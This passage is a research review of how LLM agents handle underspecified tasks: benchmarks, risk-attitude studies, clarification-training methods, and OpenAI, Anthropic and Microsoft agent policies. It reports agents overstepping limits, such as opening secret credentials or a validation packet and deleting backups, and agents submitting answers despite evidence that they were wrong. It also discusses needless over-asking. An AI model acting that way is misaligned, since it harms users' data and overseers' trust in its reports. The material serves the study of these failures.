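This reply is convincing only if the agent had some reason to ask, and in at least one task it had very little. In that task, the agent has to find three meeting times and draft an invitation. In the full version, one tool's description includes a warning that the tool exposes protected credentials and isn't needed. In the version with missing constraints, the warning is gone, the tool offers "the complete validation packet for this task", and the user tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opens the packet is doing what the user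 suggested. Huang and colleagues' instructions for writing the tasks allowed this kind of encouragement in the missing-constraint versions, so the 4.7% compliance rate partly measures how agents respond to being encouraged.

The ambiguous version of the same task is a fairer test. Its instructions forbid retrieving clearly secret material but describe the packet as something used to complete the submission, so a careful reader could see the conflict. Across all tasks with ambiguous constraints, agents asked in 5.8% of runs and broke a rule in 53%, which is better evidence of poor judgement.

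In a task with ambiguous constraints that involved writing a report on access logs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened internal metadata and secret material when it ran in Codex. In one NanoBot run, the same model finished the task with five ordinary tool calls and opened neither. The two reports were identical, so the extra material didn't improve the result, and the agent in Codex could have left it alone without asking anyone.

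The scores for missing constraints are therefore reasonable as a measure of harm but too harsh as a measure of an agent's judgement. If an agent deletes finance backups that a company must keep for seven years, the company loses them whether or not anyone told the agent about the rule. The ambiguous versions are a better measure of how cautious an agent is, because they gave it something to notice.

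### Stable profiles in poker

Some evidence for lasting differences between models comes from games. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play no-limit Texas Hold'em, a poker game with partly hidden cards. For the betting round before the shared cards appear, they measured how often each model chose to put chips in (participation) and how often it raised the bet (proactiveness).

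Each model played 30 sessions of 100 hands against copies of itself. GPT-5.4 was the most aggressive, entering about 45% of hands and raising in about 21%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro entered 18% to 23% and raised in 6% to 15%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro fell in between. The differences between models were larger than the variation between one model's sessions.

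The profiles mostly stayed the same when the opponents changed. When the six models played each other, four showed no significant change. GPT-5.4 became more aggressive and Gemini 3.1 Pro more cautious, so the two extremes moved further apart.

The researchers then raised the big blind, a forced bet that sets the cost of entering a hand, from 10 chips to 50, 100 and 200, while players still started with 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reacted most, and its participation fell by nearly five percentage points per step. GPT-5.4 mainly cut back on raising. Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed on either measure, and it also changed little when the researchers reduced only its own chips.

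Rong and colleagues point out that Gemini's steadiness, which looks like a strong trait, could also come from ignoring signals that should matter. Similarly, if an agent on the backups task asks as often when deleted files go to a recycle folder as when they disappear forever, it is predictable but isn't weighing the consequences.

The poker study compares play across repeats, opponents and stakes, but not across prompts or harnesses, because every model received the same prompt template and just returned a move. Two of its models also appear in the HiL-Bench results, where Gemini 3.1 Pro, the more cautious poker player, asked more questions than GPT-5.4. But two models are too few to show that a model's poker play predicts how often it asks questions.

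### Why a stable gambler may be an unstable agent

Mikaelson and colleagues gave models a simpler choice, between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds of a higher or lower payoff. They looked for the sure amount at which a model stops choosing the gamble and takes the sure amount instead. If the gamble pays 20 tokens (points with no outside value) or nothing, a risk-neutral player switches at 10 and a cautious one switches at a lower amount.

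GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly changed their switching points when the researchers reworded the question or reordered the options. Claude Opus 5's moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw all the sure amounts together or separately. But stability under rewording didn't guarantee consistency across stakes. As the gamble's average payoff rose from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from risk-neutral to accepting a sure amount about 8% below that average. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 went from accepting about 5% below it to about 15% below.

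Five of the nine models also changed their choices depending on who would receive the tokens, and all five were at least as cautious for a person as for anyone else. Kimi K3 switched at 9.6 tokens when playing for itself and 7.8 when playing for a person. Results from tests in which a model chooses for itself might therefore not match how it acts for a user.

Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models choose consistently across wordings because they calculate the average payoff, which doesn't depend on how the question is phrased. They found some support for this in realistic scenarios. Rewording barely changed the models' choices when a scenario stated that a low result would trigger a fixed consequence, such as closing a bridge, but small changes in wording had a much larger effect when the scenario left open whether to pursue the best figure or show restraint.

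An underspecified task resembles the second kind of scenario. "Clear out the old backups" gives no probabilities or payoffs, and the agent has to decide whether finishing the job matters more than protecting the files. A model that is almost perfectly stable on gambles could still be inconsistent here, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that choices between lotteries may not predict what agents do.

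### How one sentence in the prompt changes behaviour

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) studied agents that share a limited resource, such as electricity. In each round, three or four agents independently decided whether to request one unit, knowing that only one or two units were available. An agent scored a point if it requested a unit and there were enough for every request, or if it held back and there weren't. Otherwise it lost a point.

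The researchers sorted 154 agents from 43 experiments into three groups by their behaviour:

| Group | Share of agents | Rounds with a request | Longest wait for a unit, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 24.7% | 20% | 73.5 rounds |
| Aggressive | 27.3% | 59% | 10.6 rounds |
| Opportunistic | 48.1% | 85% | 35.0 rounds |

"Aggressive" has a different meaning here than it does for an agent that fills gaps with assumptions. The "aggressive" group made requests less often than the "opportunistic" group and had the most success per request.

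Most agents had a short personality description in their prompt, and it strongly affected which group they joined. Of the agents told that they were cautious and preferred to avoid crowds, 58% became conservative. Of those told to be optimistic, 73% became opportunistic. Agents without a description most often became aggressive (43%). When three agents competed for one unit, requests exceeded supply in 25% of rounds if all three were cautious and in 89% if all three were optimistic.

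The three named groups are less well established than they appear, because the researchers set the sorting method to produce three groups and it would have done so with any data. The experiments also varied the models, the number of agents, the length of the game and the amount of deliberate randomness at the same time. Many of the models were old, including GPT-3.5. But the effect of the prompt is probably real, because the contrast between the cautious and optimistic groups is large and all the runs in those two groups used the larger models.

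In poker and resource sharing, unlike in unclear tasks, the player knows the rules and what counts as winning, and can't ask anyone for help. Folding a weak hand or skipping a round avoids a known risk, whereas asking what "old" means removes uncertainty about what the user wants. The model rankings and percentages from these games therefore don't apply to unclear tasks.

Sensitivity to prompts also appears in tests with unclear tasks. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 asked more often when the prompt stressed asking. Qwen 3 Coder did not ask under any prompt, which looks more like a trait of the model, although an agent that never asks may just be unable to notice missing information.

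### Which comparisons are safe

The safest comparison is between two combinations of model and harness on the same tasks, with the same prompt and the same way of reaching the user. For example, in Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Flash asked in 12.6% of AM-Bench's incomplete runs and GPT-5.6 Luna in 7.2%. That difference is useful to people who use these models in Codex for similar work, but it doesn't show how the models compare with another prompt or in another harness.

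When a study changes the model and the harness together, we can't tell which one caused a difference in behavior. UnderSpecBench found that DeepSeek-V4 in OpenCode acted more often than Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, but the harness could account for part of that difference. HiL-Bench attributes failure patterns to particular model families, but it observed them in a single harness, and they might change in another.

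A general claim about a model needs the same result in several harnesses and for several kinds of missing information. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) tests consistency in a suitable way, by ranking the models separately on each task and measuring how well the rankings agree. Researchers could do the same across harnesses and prompts. Ranks are more useful than raw question rates for this purpose because a harness that encourages questions can raise every model's rate without changing which model asks most.

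Narrow claims about a model are more likely to hold across settings than broad ones. In AM-Bench, GPT-5.6 Luna asked a question in at most 2.1% of runs in every harness, whether the constraints were ambiguous or missing. Of the benchmark's results, this comes closest to showing a tendency that belongs to the model, and a user could act on it by stating every limit in advance. But Huang and colleagues didn't vary the prompt, so a single instruction to check permissions first might change this behavior.

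## Why do agents guess, and can training change it?

An agent that guesses has either missed the gap in its task or noticed it and carried on. Both happen, and they need different remedies. If an agent on the backups task never considers that "old" could mean "replaced by a newer copy", it needs help finding other readings. If it considers both readings and deletes files anyway, it needs a reason to stop. Researchers have used training to reduce both problems, mostly with small models and simulated users.

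### Missing the gap or carrying on anyway

In HiL-Bench's failed runs, the GPT models mostly missed the gaps, while Claude Opus 4.6 more often noticed that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. This difference shrinks when agents have a tool for asking questions. Elfeki and colleagues examined database runs in which an agent with this tool pursued the wrong goal or invented information. In 8 of 20 such runs, Claude submitted an answer despite clear evidence that it was wrong, as did GPT-5.3-Codex in 12 of 34, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 11 of 35 and GPT-5.4 in 6 of 21.

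*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested separately whether models recognize ambiguity and whether they act on it. Of its 1,000 factual questions, 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which could refer to any of three films. Ten models answered the questions in one test and judged whether they were ambiguous in another. They took both tests with and without relevant Wikipedia passages. The table gives averages over the ten models.

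| | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions that models judged ambiguous | 62% | 59% |
| Clear questions that models judged ambiguous | 49% | 38% |
| Ambiguous questions on which models asked for clarification | 1.2% | 0.4% |

Models often called a question ambiguous when asked to judge it, but almost never asked for clarification when answering it. GPT-4.1, for example, recognised 76% of the ambiguous questions but asked for clarification on about 0.3% of them.

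However, the models recognised ambiguity less well than the 62% suggests, because they also called half of the clear questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B gave that label to 70% of ambiguous questions and 68% of clear ones, so it barely distinguished the two. A model that asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous would often interrupt users needlessly.

The documents made models less likely to ask, even though they helped most models tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. The difference between the first two rows of the table grew from 13 to 21 percentage points, and grew for nine of the ten models. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat supporting passages as a sign that they can answer the question. On iPrefBench, Qwen3.8-27B similarly asked about fewer of the details only the user knew as it received more of the user's history. This matters for agents because they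 collect documents as they work.

Two features of the study probably exaggerate the gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it. The researchers told the models to answer directly, so some may have been following that instruction. The other test drew the models' attention to ambiguity, and a model may recognise ambiguity when someone points to it but miss it while answering. The models were also old, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest.

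Models ask far more often when they have to choose between asking and answering. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave ten models this choice at each turn of 6,120 short dialogues. Every dialogue opens with an ambiguous request, such as "Tell me how to reach London." GPT-4.1 chose to ask after 78% of these requests. The requests differ from Su and Cardie's questions, but such a large difference in how often models ask probably comes mainly from offering the choice.

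The simulated user then replies in one of six ways. The table shows how often, on average, the ten models made the right choice next.

| User's reply | Right choice | Models chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | Answer | 65.8% |
| Refuses to clarify | Answer | 44.4% |
| Vague or partial | Ask again | 77.3% |
| Off topic | Ask again | 83.5% |
| Contradictory | Ask again | 78.9% |
| Factually wrong | Ask again | 73.3% |

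Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too early, but their results also show a lot of unnecessary asking. On average, models answered too early after 22% of the unhelpful replies, but asked again after 34% of the precise ones and 56% of the refusals. Models differed widely. Qwen-2.5-7B nearly always answered after a precise reply but also answered after most vague ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked again after 63% of the precise replies.

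The researchers also report that models do worse as a dialogue continues, with average accuracy falling from 77% on the first turn to 54% on the second and 49% on the third. However, every model's second-turn score is within one percentage point of its first-turn score multiplied by its average score in the comparison of user replies. This would happen if a model got credit for the second turn only when it had also chosen correctly on the first. Much of the decline may therefore come from counting earlier mistakes again in later turns, so it is weak evidence that models become hastier.

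### How training could teach guessing

Developers train chat models partly on human ratings. Raters compare replies to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind they prefer. If raters don't see how the conversation continues after each reply, a confident guess can look more helpful than a question, because a question only helps once the user has answered it.

In 2024, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues proposed this as a reason why chatbots answer vague requests directly, in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*. They also suspected that raters and users have different preferences. A rater may like a long reply that covers several possibilities, but the user has to read it all.

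Their experiment shows that rating single replies can miss the later benefit of asking questions. GPT-4 recommended films to a simulated user who had stated only some of their requirements. The researchers scored recommendations by the share of requirements that the films met. A clarifying question scored zero on the first turn because it recommended nothing. By the second turn, conversations that began with a few questions scored higher than those that began with recommendations, especially when the original request left out most of the requirements. Yet GPT-4 usually answered directly by default, even when the request was severely incomplete.

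This fits the idea that ratings cause guessing, but doesn't prove it. Herlihy and colleagues call the explanation a conjecture, and they tested a finished model rather than training one. Better evidence would come from training two copies of the same model, one on ratings of single replies and the other on ratings of whole conversations, and comparing them. In 2025, Zhang, Knox and Choi made this kind of comparison possible with a method that simulates later turns of a conversation and uses them to relabel the preferences.

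Benchmarks may add to the pressure to guess. Elfeki and colleagues point out that most give a lucky guess the same score as an answer the agent has confirmed. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of guessing correctly what "old" means, and the test gives one point for a right result and zero otherwise. If nobody is available to answer questions, guessing scores 0.3 points on average and stopping to ask scores zero. An agent trained on such tests would learn to guess. If the test deducted one point for a wrong result, guessing would average −0.4 points, and stopping to ask would score higher.

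In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that clarification helped older models answer factual questions, which is evidence against the idea that models guess because they can't use the answers they would get. Given a clarifying question together with the user's answer, GPT-3 improved from 52% to 62% accuracy, and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 40% to 51%. On translation, which they were already poor at, the Llama models did worse with clarification. Zhang and Choi didn't study how training affects asking, so their results can't show whether ratings or benchmarks cause guessing.

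The most direct evidence on why agents guess comes from *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026). The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer questions about financial tables, with a simulated user available to clarify. When rewarded only for correct final answers, the model asked for clarification on 8.7% of ambiguous questions. With an added reward for asking at the right time, it asked on 76.3%. Both versions had the same starting model, data and simulated user, so the difference came from the reward.

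This shows that rewarding correct answers can leave a model guessing even when asking questions carries no penalty. One likely reason is that the model never asked for clarification before this stage of training. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns a high score, so it can't strengthen behaviour that hardly ever occurs. Commercial models are much larger and trained differently, so they may guess for other reasons.

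### Rewarding each useful question

Elfeki and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on HiL-Bench tasks. They trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested them on 30 unseen tasks of each kind. They didn't use Ask-F1 itself as the reward, because a single score at the end of a run gives little guidance about which questions helped. They used three rewards instead:

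- 0.3 points for each question about a real gap
- −0.1 points for each irrelevant or repeated question
- at the end, the share of the task's gaps that the agent had asked about, from 0 to 1

Suppose the backups task has three gaps, and the agent asks what "old" means and whether the user wants a summary by email. It earns 0.3 for the first question, loses 0.1 for the second, and gets 0.33 for covering one of the three gaps. Its total is 0.53, compared with zero for an agent that asks nothing.

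Training improved question precision and gap recall on unseen tasks of the same kind. Training on database tasks also improved the agent's questions on software tasks, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller. Pass rates rose too, even though the agent earned no points for completing a task. This supports the researchers' view that poor questions were limiting the model's performance.

The reward encourages asking even when the agent only faintly suspects a gap. On a task with four gaps, a question about a new one earns 0.3 points immediately and 0.25 at the end, while a useless question loses 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of finding a gap is above about 15%. But the penalty prevents an agent from scoring well by asking about everything. On a task with five gaps, an agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four gaps scores −2.6, while an agent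 that asks a single good question scores 0.5.

Precision rose along with recall, so the model's questions got better, not just more numerous. It is less clear that the model learned when to ask, because every training task contained at least three gaps and there were no tasks where it should have asked nothing.

Elfeki and colleagues take the gains across domains as evidence that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve alone. The model may instead have learned that these tasks always contain several gaps and that the question tool answers only narrow questions. Those lessons would carry over equally well between the database and software tasks, which share the same tool and design. Testing the trained model on tasks with no gaps, such as the complete tasks in AgentAbstain, would help distinguish the two explanations.

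### Rewarding what the reply changes

Li and colleagues' method, CIGAsk, uses separate rewards for what the model asks and when it asks. In one example, a user wants to know "the operating loss carryforward amount", but the table gives figures for both 2018 and 2019. The user only repeats the request when the model asks "Could you provide more context?", but gives the year when it asks "Which period are you asking about?"

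To reward the better question, the method measures how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, y:

information gain = log P(y | conversation with the reply) − log P(y | conversation without the reply)

If a reply raises the probability from 20% to 80%, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. The researchers multiply this by 0.3, so the question gets about 0.42 points. If the reply doesn't change the probability, the question gets no points.

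The probabilities come from a copy of the model that stays fixed during training. When the model being trained supplied them instead, it asked for clarification on only 23% of ambiguous questions. In that setup, the standard for scoring the model's questions changes as it trains.

A separate reward covers the decision to ask:

| Question | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
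| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Li and colleagues removed each reward in turn to see what it contributed. The table gives results on 1,952 questions about financial tables and text. The answer score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the wording of the final answer matches that of the correct answer.

| Training reward | Answer score | Asked on ambiguous questions | Asked on clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
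| Correct answers only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Correct answers and information gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Correct answers and the decision to ask | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The reward for deciding to ask accounts for most of the increase in asking, while information gain mainly makes the questions more useful. Each row comes from one training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

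CIGAsk taught the model when to ask, since the trained model asked for clarification over three times as often on ambiguous questions as on clear ones. But only 16% of the dataset's questions are ambiguous. If the test set has the same mix, the model asked on about 270 ambiguous questions and 430 clear ones, so about three in five of its requests for clarification were unnecessary. The method worked much better when the starting model was Gemma-2-9B, which asked on 81.3% of ambiguous questions and 3.1% of clear ones.

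The method also needs someone to label each training question as ambiguous or clear. This is feasible for questions about a table, but much harder for everyday agent tasks, where the label depends on what the user wants and what the agent can find.

It is uncertain how well the skill carries over to other kinds of question. The model asked for clarification on 9.4% of NQ Open, a set of factual questions it hadn't trained on. Li and colleagues interpret this low rate as restraint, but it may mean that the model missed most of the ambiguity. NQ Open comes from the Natural Questions collection, and Su and Cardie cite earlier research showing that more than half of that collection's questions are underspecified.

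### Comparing asking with carrying on

An informative question doesn't always improve the agent's work, so Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, reward questions by comparing what happens with and without them. Their method works as follows:

1. It pauses a training conversation at a point where the agent could ask something.
2. It runs several continuations in which the agent first asks a particular question from a fixed menu, and several in which the agent proceeds as it normally would. The simulated user has the same goal in all of them.
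3. It subtracts the average task score after proceeding from the average score after asking. The researchers call the difference the residual query value.
4. It trains a small model, the controller, to predict this value, and trains the agent on the results of the same runs.
5. It repeats the process with the updated agent and controller.

After training, the controller picks the question with the highest predicted value. If that value is above zero, the controller has the agent ask the question. Otherwise the agent continues the task, and it can still ask a question of its own.

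The repetition matters because a question's value changes as the agent improves. Suppose an agent on the backups task deletes the right files 70% of the time without asking and 95% of the time after asking. Asking adds 25 percentage points. If the agent then learns to read the backup script and gets 90% right without asking, the same question adds only five. When the researchers stopped updating the controller after its initial training, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points in the six settings they checked.

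CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings tested with Qwen3-4B, a small model. The table shows four of these settings. The IN3 test measures whether an agent asks about incomplete instructions and proceeds with complete ones.

| Test | Before training | Rewarded for task results only | Best alternative | CLEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel requests | 26.7% | 42.3% | 50.5% | 63.7% |
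| Judging instructions (IN3) | 65.7% | 66.1% | 77.5% | 84.0% |
| Airline customer service | 23.8% | 24.3% | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Telecoms customer service | 20.0% | 24.2% | 24.2% | 24.9% |

The IN3 result is the best evidence that CLEAT teaches agents when to ask, because an agent that just asked more would do better on incomplete instructions but worse on complete ones. Rewarding task results alone barely changed the IN3 score, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that a reward for correct answers does little to teach asking. CLEAT's advantage in customer service was small, and on the telecoms tasks it was well within the variation between training runs.

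The agent also learned something that didn't depend on the controller, since it still scored 59.5% on travel requests when it chose its own questions. Using information gain to decide which questions to test during training lowered scores by 3.3 points on the airline tasks and 2.0 points on the telecoms tasks, compared with no guidance.

Huang and colleagues set the threshold for asking at zero, and the task score penalizes questions only if the benchmark does. Without a penalty, the controller will interrupt the user for even the smallest predicted gain. A busy user would need a higher threshold. Because its menu is fixed, the controller also can't suggest a question its designers didn't anticipate. The training needs many continuations from the same moment with the same user, which is possible only in simulation.

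### Training a model to ask less

Training doesn't always increase the number of questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* describes a small model, the clarifier, that monitors an agent's tool calls and can ask the user a question after each one. The clarifier's reward is how much the user's reply raises the probability it assigns to the user's true goal. Not asking scores zero and an unhelpful question can score below zero, so the reward can favor not asking.

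The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter clarifier on shopping tasks, then tested it on shopping and airline tasks with a larger model as the agent. The table shows the average success rate across the two kinds of task.

| Clarifier | Success rate | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 0 |
| Before training | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Trained on another model's ratings of its questions | 13.2% | 2.9 |
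| Trained on information gain | 17.8% | 1.3 |

The trained clarifier asked less than a third as many questions as before, and the agent did slightly better, which is strong evidence that the clarifier became more selective. The clarifier that learned from ratings did as well on the shopping tasks but much worse on the airline ones, which suggests that a judge can rate a question highly even when it doesn't help the agent.

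The evidence for better task results is weaker. The agent succeeded on only 18% of tasks even when it had the user's full intent from the start, so clarification had little room to help. The airline test also had just 50 tasks, so its gain of three percentage points amounts to one or two tasks per run. The average gain across five different agents was 3.7 points.

The researchers also made the simulated user reveal details only in response to specific, relevant questions, because otherwise the clarifier could earn rewards with vague ones.

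### Changing behaviour without retraining

The simplest alternative to training is a better prompt. Herlihy and colleagues told GPT-4 to ask about important details only if the user hadn't given them, and otherwise to answer directly. It then asked many questions when requests were severely incomplete and fewer when they were slightly incomplete, and it mostly answered complete requests directly. A vaguer instruction to consider whether it had enough information hardly changed its behaviour.

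Prompting may not get weaker models to ask at the right times. Li and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B a prompt that let it choose between asking and answering at each turn. It asked for clarification on 41% of clear questions but only 33% of ambiguous ones.

A more specific kind of prompt, uncertainty decomposition, has the agent report its uncertainty about the request separately from its confidence in an action. This is meant to help the agent decide when to ask, since an agent that is unsure only of the right command can look it up instead. But it depends on the agent reporting accurately. Su and Cardie's models labeled half of the clear questions ambiguous, so an agent built on one of them could still ask far too often.

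Zhang and Choi's method, INTENT-SIM, estimates uncertainty about a request from simulated user replies instead of asking the model how sure it is. The model writes a clarifying question and then ten possible replies from the user. A second model groups the replies that mean the same thing, and the method calculates the entropy of the groups, which measures how evenly the replies are spread across them. In one example, the request is to translate "There, on the trunk", and 60% of the simulated replies concern a car and 40% a piece of luggage. The entropy is 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1 for two groups, so the request is a good candidate for a clarifying question.

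Each method could ask only a fixed number of clarifying questions, so none could do better just by asking more. When GPT-3 could ask for clarification on 30% of the factual questions, INTENT-SIM achieved 49% of the improvement that would have come from asking about all of them, compared with the 30% expected from choosing at random. The advantage was smaller or absent in other settings, and with one Llama 2 model INTENT-SIM did no better than chance at finding the factual questions that clarification would help with.

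Another approach, used in Ask or Assume, has one agent look for missing information while another writes the code. It solved 69.4% of a set of incomplete software tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. The higher success rate doesn't show whether the system chose better moments to ask or just asked more. Fang and colleagues' comparison with CONTRA, on different programming tasks, suggests it asked more, because Ask or Assume covered slightly more gaps than a model deciding for itself but asked less precise questions.

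Luo and colleagues divide the work further in ClarifyAgent, which calls the same model five times at each turn. Separate steps extract what the user has said, predict how cooperative the user is, track which details are missing or contradictory, choose between asking and answering, and write the reply. With Llama-3.1-8B, the share of correct choices rose from 71% to 88%. The system asked more often after vague replies and more often stopped asking when the user refused to clarify. With Qwen-2.5-7B, it also improved in both situations, but it correctly answered after only 85% of precise replies, down from 97%.

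These gains may be hard to reproduce outside the benchmark. ClarifyAgent sorts users into the same six types the researchers used to build the benchmark, and the type largely determines whether asking or answering counts as correct. A real user's reply may fit several of these types or none.

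## What do developers want agents to do, and what do deployed agents do?

OpenAI and Anthropic want agents to fill in small details themselves and check with the user before doing something that is hard to undo. Microsoft's draft rules put human control ahead of finishing the task. The companies differ mainly on how early an agent should check and how much it may do while it waits. Anthropic's usage data shows that its coding agent, Claude Code, asks more often on harder tasks, but the data can't show how often it should have asked and didn't.

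### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how its models should behave. The newest version dates from 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI says in its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

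The version that OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier has detailed rules for unclear requests. If a model can't tell what the user wants, it should give an answer that fits several readings of the request or make a safe guess, stating its assumptions and asking questions where appropriate. It should also avoid trivial questions and assume that users want roughly what an average reasonable person would. Agents have to be more careful when the user's goals are unclear, "minimizing expected irreversible costs that could arise from a misunderstanding".

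This rule is close to the expected-loss calculation for the backups task, but it counts only losses the user can't reverse. It therefore gives the agent little reason to ask what "old" means if the user can restore deleted files. The agent still has to judge how likely and how serious a mistake must be to justify interrupting someone.

OpenAI accepts that agents will fill in many details. In March 2026, when OpenAI explained its approach to the Model Spec, it said that it expects agents to do this autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects. The 2025 rules limit this freedom by requiring the agent and the user to share an understanding of three things:

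- which sub-goals the agent may pursue
- which side effects are acceptable, including money spent and data accessed
- when the agent must stop for clarification or approval

The product's design can settle some of this, as when a user switches on automatic code changes. Otherwise the agent can propose the limits itself. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London and tells the agent to book everything. The agent first lists its assumptions, including three nights near Canary Wharf, a $4,000 budget and a preference for non-stop flights, then asks whether to go ahead. The user can correct several assumptions in one reply, before the agent spends anything.

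OpenAI also warns against asking for too many trivial confirmations, because users may get used to approving everything. Claude Code's users approve nearly all of its permission prompts, so they may already have this habit.

Another of OpenAI's examples closely resembles the backups task. A user asks an agent to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails from the last six months. OpenAI wants the agent to offer a list of the newsletters before unsubscribing and suggest archiving the emails instead of deleting them. It considers immediate bulk deletion a violation. This standard is cautious, since the user specifies the action, the type of email and the period, making the request clearer than "clear out the old backups".

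### What changed in 2026

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 version of the spec with its predecessor and judged the two similar in practice. The new version discusses at greater length following both the wording and the purpose of an instruction. Under it, a model should seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative, and should check with users who might not endorse their request on reflection. The model must not get around a restriction by having another agent take the forbidden action.

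OpenAI also lowered the authority of its rule on controlling side effects from "root", which users can't override, to "user-level", which they can override explicitly. A user can therefore set the rule aside by writing "delete them permanently and don't check with me". Mowshowitz regrets the change but cites an assessment from Opus, an Anthropic model, that it makes no functional difference given what users could already do. Under the 2025 rules, for example, a user could approve a wider scope.

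An earlier update, in August 2026, clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). The earlier request to cancel a flight reservation could contain such a premise, because it assumed there was only one reservation.

The October version also has a new section on information from memory, files and earlier conversations. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model should disclose its assumption or ask when something is unclear, sensitive or costly. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should ask before paying if the bank details have changed. A model should also not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. If the user once told the agent to delete logs after thirty days, it shouldn't assume that backups also count as old after thirty days. The iPrefBench results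 suggest that agents find this difficult.

Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples because their answers are obvious and so teach a model little about hard cases. The bill-payment example has this weakness, since changed bank details are a familiar sign of fraud and few people would object to an agent asking about them. The backups request is harder because both readings of "old" are ordinary and nothing looks suspicious.

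The Model Spec describes what OpenAI is aiming for, and the company acknowledges that its models in use don't yet fully follow it.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models with a document it calls a constitution. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI mostly writes rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to consider the user's underlying goals and unstated standards. In the earlier example of a shop's checkout, this would mean making retries safe but only proposing the refunds.

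Askell and colleagues consider waiting for a person a real drawback on long autonomous tasks. They want Claude to limit the delay by finding a way to ask someone a question while it continues other work, or by making its choices clear and reversible. But they ask it to be especially cautious before a potentially destructive action, because a pause is most likely to be worth the delay then. This agrees with the value-of-information calculation.

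### Microsoft's draft code

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which covers its in-house models (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). The draft is meant to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*), so it is not evidence of how Microsoft's current models behave.

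Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). For example, if a retention lock prevented an agent from deleting a payroll backup, the agent would have to leave the lock on and let the task fail, even if it had enough access to switch the lock off. The draft also ranks human control above capability, autonomy and completing a task.

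OpenAI and Anthropic have similar rules for agents that can't complete a task within set limits. OpenAI tells an agent that can't finish within its agreed scope to notify the user and seek approval. At Anthropic, Askell and colleagues would rather Claude report that it can't see a way to do the task as specified than subvert a safeguard.

This kind of rule works best when the agent encounters a visible barrier. It doesn't help an agent that doesn't know about the company's seven-year rule for finance backups. It also doesn't define "old", and an agent that picks the wrong meaning may not break any rule.

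### The backups request under each set of rules

The table applies the companies' general rules to three versions of the backups task. The entries are interpretations, and a model trained on these documents might behave differently.

| Situation | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Old" has two readings, and the user is available | Show the user which files would go and suggest archiving them, before changing anything | Do the work that doesn't depend on the answer, and ask before the first disputed deletion | Probably ask, because human control ranks above finishing |
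| The user is away until morning | Make only assumptions that would be acceptable under either reading | Leave a question, continue with other work and keep any choices reversible | Leave the task unfinished if finishing would mean working around a rule |
| A lock blocks a deletion | Report the lock and ask for permission to go further | Report that the task can't go ahead as specified | Let the task fail |

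The companies differ most on the first two versions. In OpenAI's email example, the agent checks its plan before it does anything. Anthropic's approach allows an agent to go further before it asks, so it might check every file's date and remove the year-old payroll backup, which is old on either reading. The difference is minor if the user answers within a minute. If the user is away overnight, an agent that waits for approval of its whole plan could lose hours it could have spent on useful work, while one that starts early could delete the payroll backup when the user also wanted to keep it.

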